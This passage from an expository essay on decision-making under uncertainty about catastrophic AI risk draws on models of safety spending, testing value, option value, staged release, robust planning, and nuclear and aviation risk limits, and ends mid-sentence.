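The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk from AI. Price objected that the editors hadn't shown the risk to be low enough to dismiss. Because wrongly ignoring a real danger could do so much harm, he thinks those who want to set it aside should carry the heavier burden of proof. Emergency doctors apply the same principle when they check for heart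 attacks in many patients who turn out not to be having one.

It makes sense to investigate at a lower probability of catastrophe than would justify stopping, because investigating usually costs much less. Suppose a 10-million-dollar study would reliably reveal the danger in time for the developer to hold off on the release. The study is worth paying for if the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe is above about 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times lower than the break-even probability for the release. So the developer should commission the study even if it thinks the release would probably be safe.

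Price goes further and suggests an acceptable level of risk. From about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, he gets roughly one accident per 10 million flights, which he offers as a very crude upper limit for AI that could threaten the species. This comparison is weaker than the rest of his argument. Applying a per-flight limit to a technology requires deciding what counts as one "flight", and an AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people, far more than any plane crash.

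In September 2026, Homeland Security Newswire published a warning against the opposite mistake, in which the possibility of extinction makes almost any sacrifice look tolerable, though we can infer little about a disaster's probability from its size. Price accepts that his principle could seem to prohibit almost anything if people can claim a large enough disaster. He would rely on the expertise of those giving the warning, and he notes that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His principle is a good reason to investigate, as the Manhattan Project's scientists did when they studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere before they tested one. But it provides no standard for deciding when the findings justify going ahead.

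### How much to spend on AI risk

Between ignoring a danger and halting a technology, a government can also spend money on making the danger smaller. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimated how much would be worthwhile. He assumes that AI will be developed and that the risk is a single chance of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. Society divides its income between consumption and spending on safety, x, which lowers the chance of extinction to:

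δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. The share φ is the part that money could remove, and a measures how effectively it does so. Society should keep spending until another dollar is worth as much in present consumption as in future life saved. Rearranged, this condition gives:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average US consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

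His full model uses more optimistic assumptions about effectiveness. In the baseline, the risk, δ₀, is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With no weight given to future generations, the best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent.

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
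|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth 5 million dollars | 8.3% |
| Future people equal in number to today's population also count | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk evenly from 0 to 2 percent and varying the other main assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

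Each simulation finds the best choice for someone who knows all the values, so the average across simulations, 8.1 percent, isn't the best choice for someone who doesn't know them. If only δ₀ were uncertain, a decision-maker maximising expected utility should use its mean, 1 percent, and spend the full 15.8 percent.

In Jones's model, optimal spending falls to zero while the risk is still well above zero. Jones gives a risk of 0.1 percent per decade as an example, and solving his equation with the other baseline values puts the threshold at about 0.24 percent. The tournament's medians fall on either side of that threshold. At a constant rate, a 3 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.39 percent per decade, which would justify spending 5 to 6 percent of GDP a year. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about 0.05 percent per decade, which would justify no spending in this model,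 though valuing future generations could change that.

Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. His weakest input is probably the effectiveness of spending, because there is no record of how a given sum changes the chance of extinction. If only a fifth of the risk can be removed, and a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of that part, the optimal spending under his equation is zero until the risk exceeds about 1.8 percent.

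## Testing, staged release and plans made to be revised

Money can buy information about a hazard as well as reduce it. With equal weights on the four estimates, the developer in the release example waits, and waiting is worth zero. If it could first learn which analyst is right, it would release on any of the three lower estimates and wait on the highest, which gives an expected value of:

(999 + 990 + 900 + 0) / 4 ≈ 722 million dollars

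No test can be worth more than that to this developer. A test that shows only whether the highest estimate is right is worth just as much, because the developer would release under any of the other three. A test that only distinguishes 10⁻⁶ from 10⁻⁵ is worth nothing, because the highest estimate keeps its 25 percent weight whatever the result, and the developer still waits.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose independent specialists try to remove the system's restrictions. Let m be the chance that they fail even though criminals would succeed, and a the chance that they raise a false alarm. In millions of dollars, the test is worth:

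722 × (1 − a) − 2,250 × m

The 2,250 is the 9-billion-dollar expected net loss on the highest estimate multiplied by its 25 percent weight. A 10 percent chance of a false alarm costs the developer 72 million dollars, and a 10 percent chance of missing the danger costs 225 million. If the specialists would miss the danger more than about 32 percent of the time, the test is worthless even without false alarms, because a clean result would leave the highest estimate with more than about 10 percent of the weight and the developer would still wait. A developer who hires a team that weak and releases when it finds nothing has made a worse decision than one who skips the test and waits.

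The value of a test also depends on the starting weights. A perfect test is worth most, about 870 million dollars, when the highest estimate starts with about 10 percent of the weight and the developer is indifferent between releasing and waiting. At 5 percent, the developer would release without a test, and a perfect test is worth 450 million dollars.

### Waiting before a step with no way back

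Information is worth more when the developer can still act on it. If a country preserves a wild valley this year, it can still build there next year, but once it builds, it can't get the wilderness back. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the chance to learn later is a reason to hold back now, even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk. Claude Henry reached similar results the same year. Economists call the extra value of holding back "quasi-option value". The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn more.

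A variant of the release example shows why all three matter. Suppose that waiting brings no safeguards, and that the system would earn 1 billion dollars a year for two years, with the same chance of catastrophe each year. A year of study would show for certain whether the highest estimate is right. That estimate has a weight of 8 percent and the others share the rest equally, so release looks worthwhile on today's evidence.

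| Plan | Expected value over two years |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | +332 million dollars |
| Wait a year without studying, then release | +166 million dollars |
| Study for a year, then release unless the highest estimate is right | +886 million dollars |
| Release now, study, and withdraw if the highest estimate is right | +1,052 million dollars |

(The figures ignore discounting and the chance that a catastrophe in the first year would end the business.)

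Studying before release is worth much more than an irreversible release, but waiting without studying is worth less than either. Waiting is worth $886 million with study and $166 million without it, and the difference of $720 million is the quasi-option value. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore be able to say what people will learn during it. If the developer can withdraw the system, it should release it immediately and study it at the same time.

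The same reasoning can support acting early if delay is the irreversible step, as it would be for patients who die before a medicine arrives. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also found that some standard conclusions need modifying when the choice is not all or nothing. That matters for AI systems because a developer can release them to any number of users. Option value also appears in business investment, where firms face uncertain projects they can't reverse. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how this relates to option value in environmental economics.

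### Learning by study and learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to an entire economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The technology grows faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then each year without one lowers μ:

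Rate of change of μ = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their illustration, μ, the probability that a disaster is coming, starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent. A sector should adopt the technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster, so the sectors with the least to lose adopt first.

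In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent. Their formula implies that no sector should adopt for about the first 18 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, the first sectors should start after about 9 years, but full adoption takes almost 60. Faster growth slows the later stages because the model makes damage proportional to the technology's power. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage.

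These results depend on Acemoglu and Lensman's stated assumption that society learns at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. They think this is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examines what happens if people discover harms only through use.

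His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, with probability μ, a larger harm d. The more widely people adopt the technology in the first period, the likelier they are to discover the harm, and full adoption always reveals it. If they can then withdraw the technology, the expected value of adopting it fully at the start is:

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

Here δ is the weight on the second period. The total is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his expression for the expected value gives a plus.) Suppose the harm is three times the benefit and δ is 0.9. A planner who couldn't learn from use should adopt only if μ is below 33 percent, while one who could should adopt if μ is below 49 percent, because they can stop after a bad first period.

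Gans compares the best level of first-period adoption with and without learning. He calls a planner optimistic if she would adopt the technology on current evidence and pessimistic if she would not.

| How people discover the harm | If they can withdraw the technology | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt sooner | Optimists adopt later; pessimists may adopt sooner |
| Through study, without use | No change | Optimists adopt later; pessimists don't change |

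Delay makes most sense when the technology would be difficult to withdraw and researchers can find the harm without exposing the public. Early use makes more sense when the harm appears only in use, the technology can be withdrawn, and the harm can be detected while it is still small. A social media algorithm that changes people's behaviour over several years might cause harm that appears only in use, since a laboratory would probably miss the effect. A catastrophe cannot be detected while it is still small. In Gans's model a period of full use always exposes the harm, but in the release example a full year of use has only a 1 in 100 chance of producing the catastrophe, even if the highest estimate is right.

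In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of a firm's technology that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how quickly it would expand the technology itself, using only the information it has.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy guarantees society a better result than this one when the regulator doesn't know what the firm is learning or how much more it values gains than losses. Such a firm is always at least as keen to expand as society is. If it stays below the cap, it must expect to benefit from waiting for possible bad news, and society benefits from the wait too. Under their assumptions, this is also the only policy offering that guarantee which the regulator would have no reason to replace partway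 through.

The guarantee doesn't cover the disagreement in the release example. The regulator in the model starts with a single probability that the technology is harmful, and the cap depends on that probability. Four regulators who each believed a different analyst could therefore set four different caps.

### What years of safe use show

Staged release means giving a system to a few users first and expanding access if nothing goes wrong. Its purpose is to learn, unlike that of the 10 percent release under minimax regret. How much the developer learns depends on what it counts as going wrong.

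If it counts only catastrophes, it learns very little. Starting from equal weights, multiply the weight on each estimate p by (1 − p)ⁿ after n years without a catastrophe, then rescale the weights to add up to 1:

| Years of full release without a catastrophe | Weight on the highest estimate | Average probability of catastrophe per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1 in 400 |
| 10 | 23% | 1 in 430 |
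| 50 | 17% | 1 in 580 |
| 114 | 9.6% | 1 in 1,005 |
| 300 | 1.6% | 1 in 5,000 |

The average falls below the break-even probability of 1 in 1,000 only after 114 failure-free years. The 3/n rule would require 3,000 because it ignores the lower estimates. If the highest estimate is right, 114 years of release have a 68 percent chance of causing the catastrophe the developer was trying to rule out. Releasing to a tenth of the users would be safer, but if the danger shrinks in proportion, gathering the same evidence would take about 1,140 years.

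Observing a hundred systems for a year each would be quicker than observing one for a century, but it works only if the systems are comparable. A safe year for a weaker system is little evidence that a stronger one is safe, and AI developers replace their systems far more often than once a century.

### Near-misses

The alternative is to count events that come before a catastrophe and happen more often. Suppose all four analysts agree that a catastrophe requires criminals to remove the system's restrictions, and that each removal has a 1 in 500 chance of ending in catastrophe. The highest of their estimates then implies five removals a year, the second highest implies one every 20 years, and the two lowest imply one every 200 years and one every 2,000 years.

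| Removals in the first year of full release | Weight on the highest estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 99% |

A quiet year now reduces the average probability of catastrophe to about 1 in 17,000. The probability falls below break-even after about 12 quiet weeks, compared with 114 years when the developer counts only catastrophes. The calculation assumes that removals occur independently at a steady rate.

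The evidence is this strong only because the analysts predict different numbers of removals. If they all expected five a year but disagreed about whether a removal could lead to a catastrophe, counting removals would not change any of the weights. The developer would have to study what happens after a removal, and waiting to see outcomes is a slow way to learn this. Ten removals without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a chance above about 26 percent that a removal leads to one.

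Detection matters as much. If the developer notices only one removal in ten, a year with no reports leaves the highest estimate with 17 percent of the weight, about what it would have after 50 years without a catastrophe. In the influenza dispute, the critics made a similar point about unnoticed infections. A company that benefits from having few reports also has little reason to search hard for events, so outsiders should be able to report them and check the logs.

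One person may see a near-miss as a safeguard failing, while another sees the remaining safeguards holding. Both are right, and the event should raise the estimated probability that the first safeguard fails and slightly lower the estimates for the later ones. Analysts can avoid much of the argument by writing down beforehand which events count and how many each of them expects. For example, an analyst who has predicted one removal in 200 years will find it harder to dismiss two in a month.

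On the highest estimate, collecting this evidence through 12 weeks of full public release would still carry an expected loss of about 2.3 billion dollars. If a tenth of the users made a tenth of the attempts, collecting the same evidence would take more than two years, which is longer than the safeguards take to build. A developer could instead pay specialists to attack the system before release. They would make many attempts without exposing the public, although they may think of different attacks from those criminals would use.

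### Running plans through many futures

Tests can't settle every uncertainty before a decision. With Robust Decision Making, a method developed at RAND, analysts look for a plan that works acceptably in many possible futures. They start with a plan and search for the futures in which it fails, instead of following the usual order of predicting the future and then choosing the best plan for it.

The people involved first agree on what they want, which plans are available and what they don't know. The analysts then use a computer model to test every plan under many combinations of the uncertain quantities, and look for a simple description of the conditions in which each plan fails. They show the decision-makers what they would give up under each plan to avoid those failures. Finally, they use the failures to design a better plan and test it under the same combinations. Planners in the Sacramento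 region, for example, tested a 2016 transport plan in 10,000 simulated futures with different fuel prices, employment levels and other conditions.

The release example can be worked out without a computer. Combining the four probabilities with three possible losses (200 billion, 1 trillion and 5 trillion dollars) and three possible benefits of early release (200 million, 1 billion and 5 billion) gives 36 futures. Releasing now does worse than waiting in nine of them, and in eight of those nine the highest probability estimate is right. The plan's weakness is therefore that it fails if criminals can remove the restrictions.

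Under a revised plan, specialists would first attack the system, and the developer would release it only if the attacks failed. If the test is reliable, this plan does worse than waiting in only one of the 36 futures, where the probability is 10⁻⁴, the loss is 5 trillion dollars and the benefit is only 200 million. The drawbacks of the revision are the cost of the test and one other future in which the developer waits when releasing would have been better. People who disagree about the probability, the loss and the benefit could still prefer this plan to an immediate release.

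The method is most useful when there are many possible plans and their results are hard to predict. If the developer could only release now or wait, finding out where release fails would not provide a better option.

### Signposts and triggers

A plan can also change as the future becomes clearer. Flood planners in the Netherlands face widely differing estimates of sea-level rise by the end of the century. They can work out how much rise a dike or storm barrier can withstand without agreeing on when the sea will reach that level. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed this idea into a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways.

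Planners draw the possible measures as routes on a map. Each route continues until the measure no longer protects people well enough, and branches show which measures could replace it. The map shows which early choices would rule out later ones, such as building houses on land that a wider dike might need. Planners also choose signposts, which are quantities to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which work on the next measure must start.

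A trigger has to allow for how long the next measure will take and how fast conditions are changing. Suppose a barrier works until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and a replacement takes 20 years to build. If the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, work must start when the rise reaches 30 centimetres. If it is rising by 2 centimetres a year, work must start at 10 centimetres.

For the AI release, the signpost could be the number of times people remove the restrictions, and the second removal could be the trigger for withdrawing the system. A company that runs the system on its own computers could withdraw it within hours, but no trigger will help once people have downloaded the model's weights.

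The sea rises slowly enough for people to measure the change and respond before a flood, but an AI hazard might have no signpost that changes in time. A plan to "monitor and adapt" deserves confidence only if its proponents can name the signpost, explain why it would change before the disaster, and show that the response would take effect soon enough.

### Two recent applications

Climate researchers have plenty of models for testing such methods. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the climate and the economy by combining published components, including five socioeconomic scenarios, two climate models and five estimates of economic damage. They found the best emissions policy for each model, tested all 100 policies in all 100 models and chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

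That policy eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than a policy that gives every model equal weight. Its peak warming averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C across the models. For all 10,000 combinations of policy and model, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C at the highest. The main reason to cut emissions so early is that emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and fifteen times as much in the worst case. The largest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

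Aversion to regret may explain less of the difference from equal weighting than the headline result suggests. Rennels and colleagues also chose a policy by its average regret instead of its maximum, and it too reached zero emissions in 2050. But average regret and average welfare should rank policies identically if both use the same weights and units, since regret only subtracts each policy's welfare from a fixed best value. The thirty-year gap between the policies chosen by the two averages must therefore come from something else, such as limiting the regret comparison to the 100 candidate policies or measuring regret in different units.

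The study also leaves out much of what this kind of planning is for. It fixes each policy at the start, so nobody learns or changes course. It includes few models of what cutting emissions costs, and no tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, describes earlier work in which including five interacting tipping points raised the initial estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon nearly eightfold.

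AI has no comparable collection of models. Mengesha and colleagues instead wrote scenarios and asked what a government would need to be able to do in each. Their criticism of likelihood rankings applied to the UK risk register. The scenarios cover loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each of these four types of threat, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination.

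A capability here is an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, raters judged whether the capability applied, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then scored its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Governments with different priorities can use the same ratings, whether they want capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing much harm or protection against only the worst scenarios.

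Under most such rules, getting institutions to act and organising a joint international response ranked near the top. When only decisive actions counted, getting institutions to act qualified in just 4 percent of scenarios, and containing a deployed system in 32 percent. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated, with no substitutes.

The team rated only a fifth of the 65 capabilities it had listed. Each received at most two ratings, mostly from team members. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the rankings tentative. The pilot shows that a small group can carry out the method, but another group might rank the capabilities quite differently. The method also doesn't specify when to start building a capability, so a government using it would still need signposts and triggers.

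### Who chooses the futures

All these methods start with a list of futures, and critics can object that the list implies probabilities no one has defended. Mengesha and colleagues accept that this applies to their own method, because if every scenario counts equally, types of event with more scenarios on the list get more weight. They cite 15 scenarios that the US government used for emergency planning. Twelve concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks.

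The 36 futures for the release have the same problem. Replacing the 10⁻⁶ estimate with 2 × 10⁻² would raise the number of futures in which immediate release fails from 9 to 17, without any new information about the system. Nine failures in 36 futures do not mean a 25 percent chance of failure, but readers given only the count may make that mistake.

Maximin and minimax regret avoid this form of the objection, because repeating a future doesn't change the worst result. But one extreme future can still reverse the decision, as one extreme estimate did for the release. In the climate study, including a model in which warming permanently slows growth means judging that possibility credible enough to influence policy.

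Robust Decision Making gives a better answer if analysts report the conditions that lead to failure instead of counting failures. Under either list, most failures occur when criminals can remove the restrictions. Security specialists would still have to estimate how likely that is, which is a narrower question than the chance of catastrophe but still one about probability.

Choosing scenarios by declared features, as Mengesha and colleagues do, also lets outsiders see which kinds of future are missing. A developer could then let its critics add them before anyone runs the plans.

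## Numerical risk limits in nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear and aviation regulators have used numerical risk limits for decades, although the accidents these limits cover are too rare for regulators to measure their frequency by counting them. A regulator that licenses dozens of reactors or aircraft types needs a consistent standard, and a limit sets the acceptable risk before anyone argues about a particular plant. The risk the plant poses still has to be estimated, and if the estimate is a wide range, someone has to decide which point in the range to compare with the limit.

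### From deaths to damaged reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals in 1986, following a recommendation from the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Under these goals, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for people living near a plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of death from all other accidents. Their added risk of fatal cancer should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from other causes. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) gives the usual figures as 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for prompt death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year for cancer. These figures imply that each year Americans otherwise have about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident and a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer.

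To calculate a neighbour's risk, analysts have to model the weather, the evacuation and the medical effects of radiation. The NRC therefore uses two measures based on earlier stages of an accident. The first is the frequency of severe damage to the reactor core, with a goal of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The second is the frequency of a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can get to safety, with a goal of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, explain that the core damage frequency stands in for the cancer goal and the large early release frequency for the goal on prompt deaths.

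The link between the second measure and its health goal is a multiplication:

Yearly risk of prompt death = frequency of large early release × chance that a release kills the neighbour

If a nuclear plant has 10⁻⁵ releases a year, a neighbour's annual risk of being killed by one stays within the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ as long as each release has no more than a 5 percent chance of killing them. For cancer, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, so at 10⁻⁴ core-damage accidents a year, each accident can have up to a 2 percent chance of causing the neighbour's death.

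The 1986 statement had also proposed a limit of 10⁻⁶ on large releases. The NRC dropped work on it in 1993 because it would have been stricter than the health goals under any definition of "large". The core-damage goal is also stricter than the health goals at most plants, according to *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a paper by the NRC's senior staff official (Travers 2000). The agency kept this goal because it wanted to prevent core damage as well as deaths. The two working goals together also set a standard for the containment building, because a plant that only just meets the core-damage goal can meet the large-early-release goal only if no more than one core-damage accident in ten leads to such a release.

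These goals concern the average person near the plant, so the result depends on how "near" is defined. A 1983 draft averaged the cancer risk over 50 miles, but the final version used 10 because averaging over the larger area would have diluted the risk. No numerical goal covers contaminated land, so an accident that emptied a city for decades but killed few people would hardly count.

Other countries have chosen different numbers. In Gordon and colleagues' survey, many regulators use 10⁻⁴ for core damage at existing plants and 10⁻⁵ at new ones, while the Dutch limit is 10⁻⁶ for both. The regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. Some countries also limit the risk added by changes to a plant. The Czech criteria allow a change that adds less than 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the yearly frequency of core damage, unless the plant's total frequency of fuel damage exceeds 10⁻⁴.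 Without the limit on the total, a series of small changes could add up to a large increase in risk.

### Which statistic to compare with the limit

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), a study of five US plants, gave a distribution for each frequency instead of a single estimate. The results for the Surry plant in Virginia, per 100,000 reactor-years, show how much the choice of statistic matters. The core-damage goal in these units is 10.

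| Cause of core damage | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal faults, including loss of power | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 13 |
| Fire | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Earthquakes, Livermore estimates | 0.04 | 1.5 | 12 | 44 |
| Earthquakes, EPRI estimates | 0.03 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 10 |

The last two rows use competing estimates of how often strong earthquakes occur, one from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power industry funds. With Livermore's estimates, the 5th and 95th percentiles are three orders of magnitude apart, and the mean is eight times the median.

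NUREG-0880, an NRC discussion paper from the early 1980s, covered the choice between the mean, the median and a stated confidence level. The median is stable because a few extreme assumptions barely change it, but it does not reflect how high the estimates in the upper half of the range are. Every median in the Surry table is well below the goal. Limiting the 95th percentile protects the public against optimistic analysts, and under that rule internal faults alone would put Surry over the goal. But the 95th percentile depends on how wide the analysts make their ranges, which is often what they know least about.

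The NRC chose the mean in 1986 because cost-benefit analyses already used means and the other death rates in the comparison are averages too. The mean is also practical because the means for separate causes add up to the mean for the whole plant, unlike medians or percentiles.

Even using the mean, whether Surry met the goal depended on which earthquake estimates were used. The means add up to 7.6 with EPRI's estimates and about 17 with Livermore's. The Livermore mean was high partly because one expert expected far stronger ground shaking than the others. After questioning its experts again, the laboratory published lower estimates in the early 1990s. In the release example, one analyst's estimate likewise raises the arithmetic mean above 1 in 1,000.

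The NRC could tolerate this ambiguity because its number was a goal. In 1990 the Commission told its staff to use the goals to shape regulations, not to decide whether to license a particular plant. When the staff considered revising the policy in 1999, a representative of the campaign group Public Citizen feared that new goals would become an excuse to relax the rules. Industry representatives feared that making the core-damage figure a fundamental goal would create a much stricter standard.

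Travers wanted the policy to distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns the inputs, such as how often a pump fails to start. Model uncertainty concerns how the plant and its operators behave, and completeness uncertainty concerns accidents that nobody has thought of. Analysts can include parameter uncertainty in a distribution fairly easily, and they can include some model uncertainty. Completeness uncertainty is missing from all four columns of the Surry table, so even the 95th percentile may be too low.

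### Checking the estimates against accidents

Three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, wrecked the cores of five power reactors in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged core per 4,000. Including smaller accidents in which some fuel melted would raise the rate. Both rates exceed the US goal of one per 10,000 reactor-years and far exceed the one per 100,000 that many countries expect of new plants.

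Three accidents are too few to measure the rate well. If they occurred independently at a steady rate, a 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 2,600, which includes the US goal. But the record is strong evidence against a worldwide average of 10⁻⁵, since at that rate the chance of three or more accidents would have been only about 1 in 900.

After Fukushima, critics pointed out that the industry's models gave much lower frequencies than this simple count. Siu and colleagues reply that the count treats all plants as interchangeable, although their risks depend heavily on design and operation, and that owners have made major safety improvements since the earlier accidents. Like NASA's dispute over the Shuttle, this one is about which reference class to use. A Soviet reactor of 1986 is poor evidence about a particular American plant today, so the record seems most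 useful as a check on the industry's average, where differences between plants matter less.

A clean record can't prove that a national fleet meets the goal either. By the 3/n rule, that would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, and the United States, with fewer than 100 reactors, would need more than 300 years to accumulate them.

### Defence in depth

The NRC never relies on the calculated frequency alone, because the calculation might omit the accident that actually happens. According to Siu and colleagues, NRC staff also consider compliance with existing regulations, safety margins, monitoring and defence in depth.

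Defence in depth means providing several layers of protection, so that people stay safe if one fails. In a typical reactor, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel surrounds the core and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Emergency planners prepare for the case in which all three fail. A containment building can hold back radioactive material even when the core melts for a reason that no analyst listed. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, but the building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. Safety margins protect against underestimates. If engineers build a pipe to withstand twice the highest pressure they expect, the actual pressure can reach almost double their estimate without causing an accident.

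Layers of protection help much less if one event can disable several of them. The tsunami at Fukushima flooded both the backup generators and the electrical equipment, and three reactors lost their cooling.

Risk calculations still help engineers decide where to put layers of protection. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 found that breaks in small pipes could contribute more to the risk than the large break that engineers had treated as the worst case. Later studies drew attention to the complete loss of electrical power, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to withstand it for a set time. These findings depend on comparing accidents within one plant, so they can hold even when the estimate of total risk is far off. The studies also led the NRC to relax some rules on combustible gas that would have done little to help in the accidents that contributed most to the risk.

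### The British bands

British regulators divide risks into three bands, using two numerical limits for each kind of harm. The Health and Safety Executive set out the approach for nuclear power in 1988. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

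"Reasonably practicable" means that the operator must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose 1,000 neighbours each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000, and a new safety system would halve it for 40 years. The system would prevent 0.2 deaths on average, which is worth 2 million dollars at 10 million dollars per life. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the system if it cost more than that. If the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, the operator must pay up to 6 million dollars.

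The nuclear regulator has similar targets for accidents that kill 100 people. Gordon and colleagues give an upper level of 10⁻⁵ a year for a whole site and a lower level of 10⁻⁷, below which the regulator generally won't spend resources seeking improvements. The regulator uses these levels to guide its decisions, not as strict legal limits.

Separate targets for large accidents matter for a hazard like the AI release. At 10 million dollars per life, the trillion-dollar loss equals 100,000 deaths. Even the highest estimate, 10⁻², gives each of 8 billion people a yearly risk of only about 1 in 8 million, which is broadly acceptable. But the two highest estimates are unacceptable under the targets for 100 deaths, while 10⁻⁵ is at the upper level and 10⁻⁶ is in the middle band. The analysts would still disagree about whether the developer may release the system. All four could agree that the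 developer must keep adding safeguards where practicable, because none of their estimates is below 10⁻⁷.

Those targets make no distinction between 100 deaths and 100,000. The Netherlands has a limit that tightens with the number of deaths, n:

Maximum yearly frequency = 10⁻³ / n²

Under the formula, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for 100 deaths and would be 10⁻¹³ for 100,000, which is one ten-millionth of the most optimistic estimate for the release. The formula reflects a reasonable dislike of large disasters, but nobody could produce evidence that a new technology met a limit that low.

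In 1998 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety suggested a similar structure for the United States, with immediate action above an upper limit and none below a goal. Travers recommended against it, partly because the rules on upgrading existing plants already worked much like this. Those rules require any upgrade a plant needs for "adequate protection", the legal standard. The NRC can generally impose other upgrades only if they bring a substantial benefit that justifies the cost. He didn't want to attach a number to adequate protection yet, because that judgment also depends on things like maintenance and quality assurance.

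### One in a billion flight-hours

The best-known limit in aviation is that each "catastrophic failure condition" of a large airliner must have an average probability of around 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour or less. A catastrophic failure is one that would be expected to kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limits for less severe failures are 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁵ for major ones.

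Regulators derived the strictest figure from the accident record of earlier airliners. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they took 10⁻⁷ as the target for all such failures together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally:

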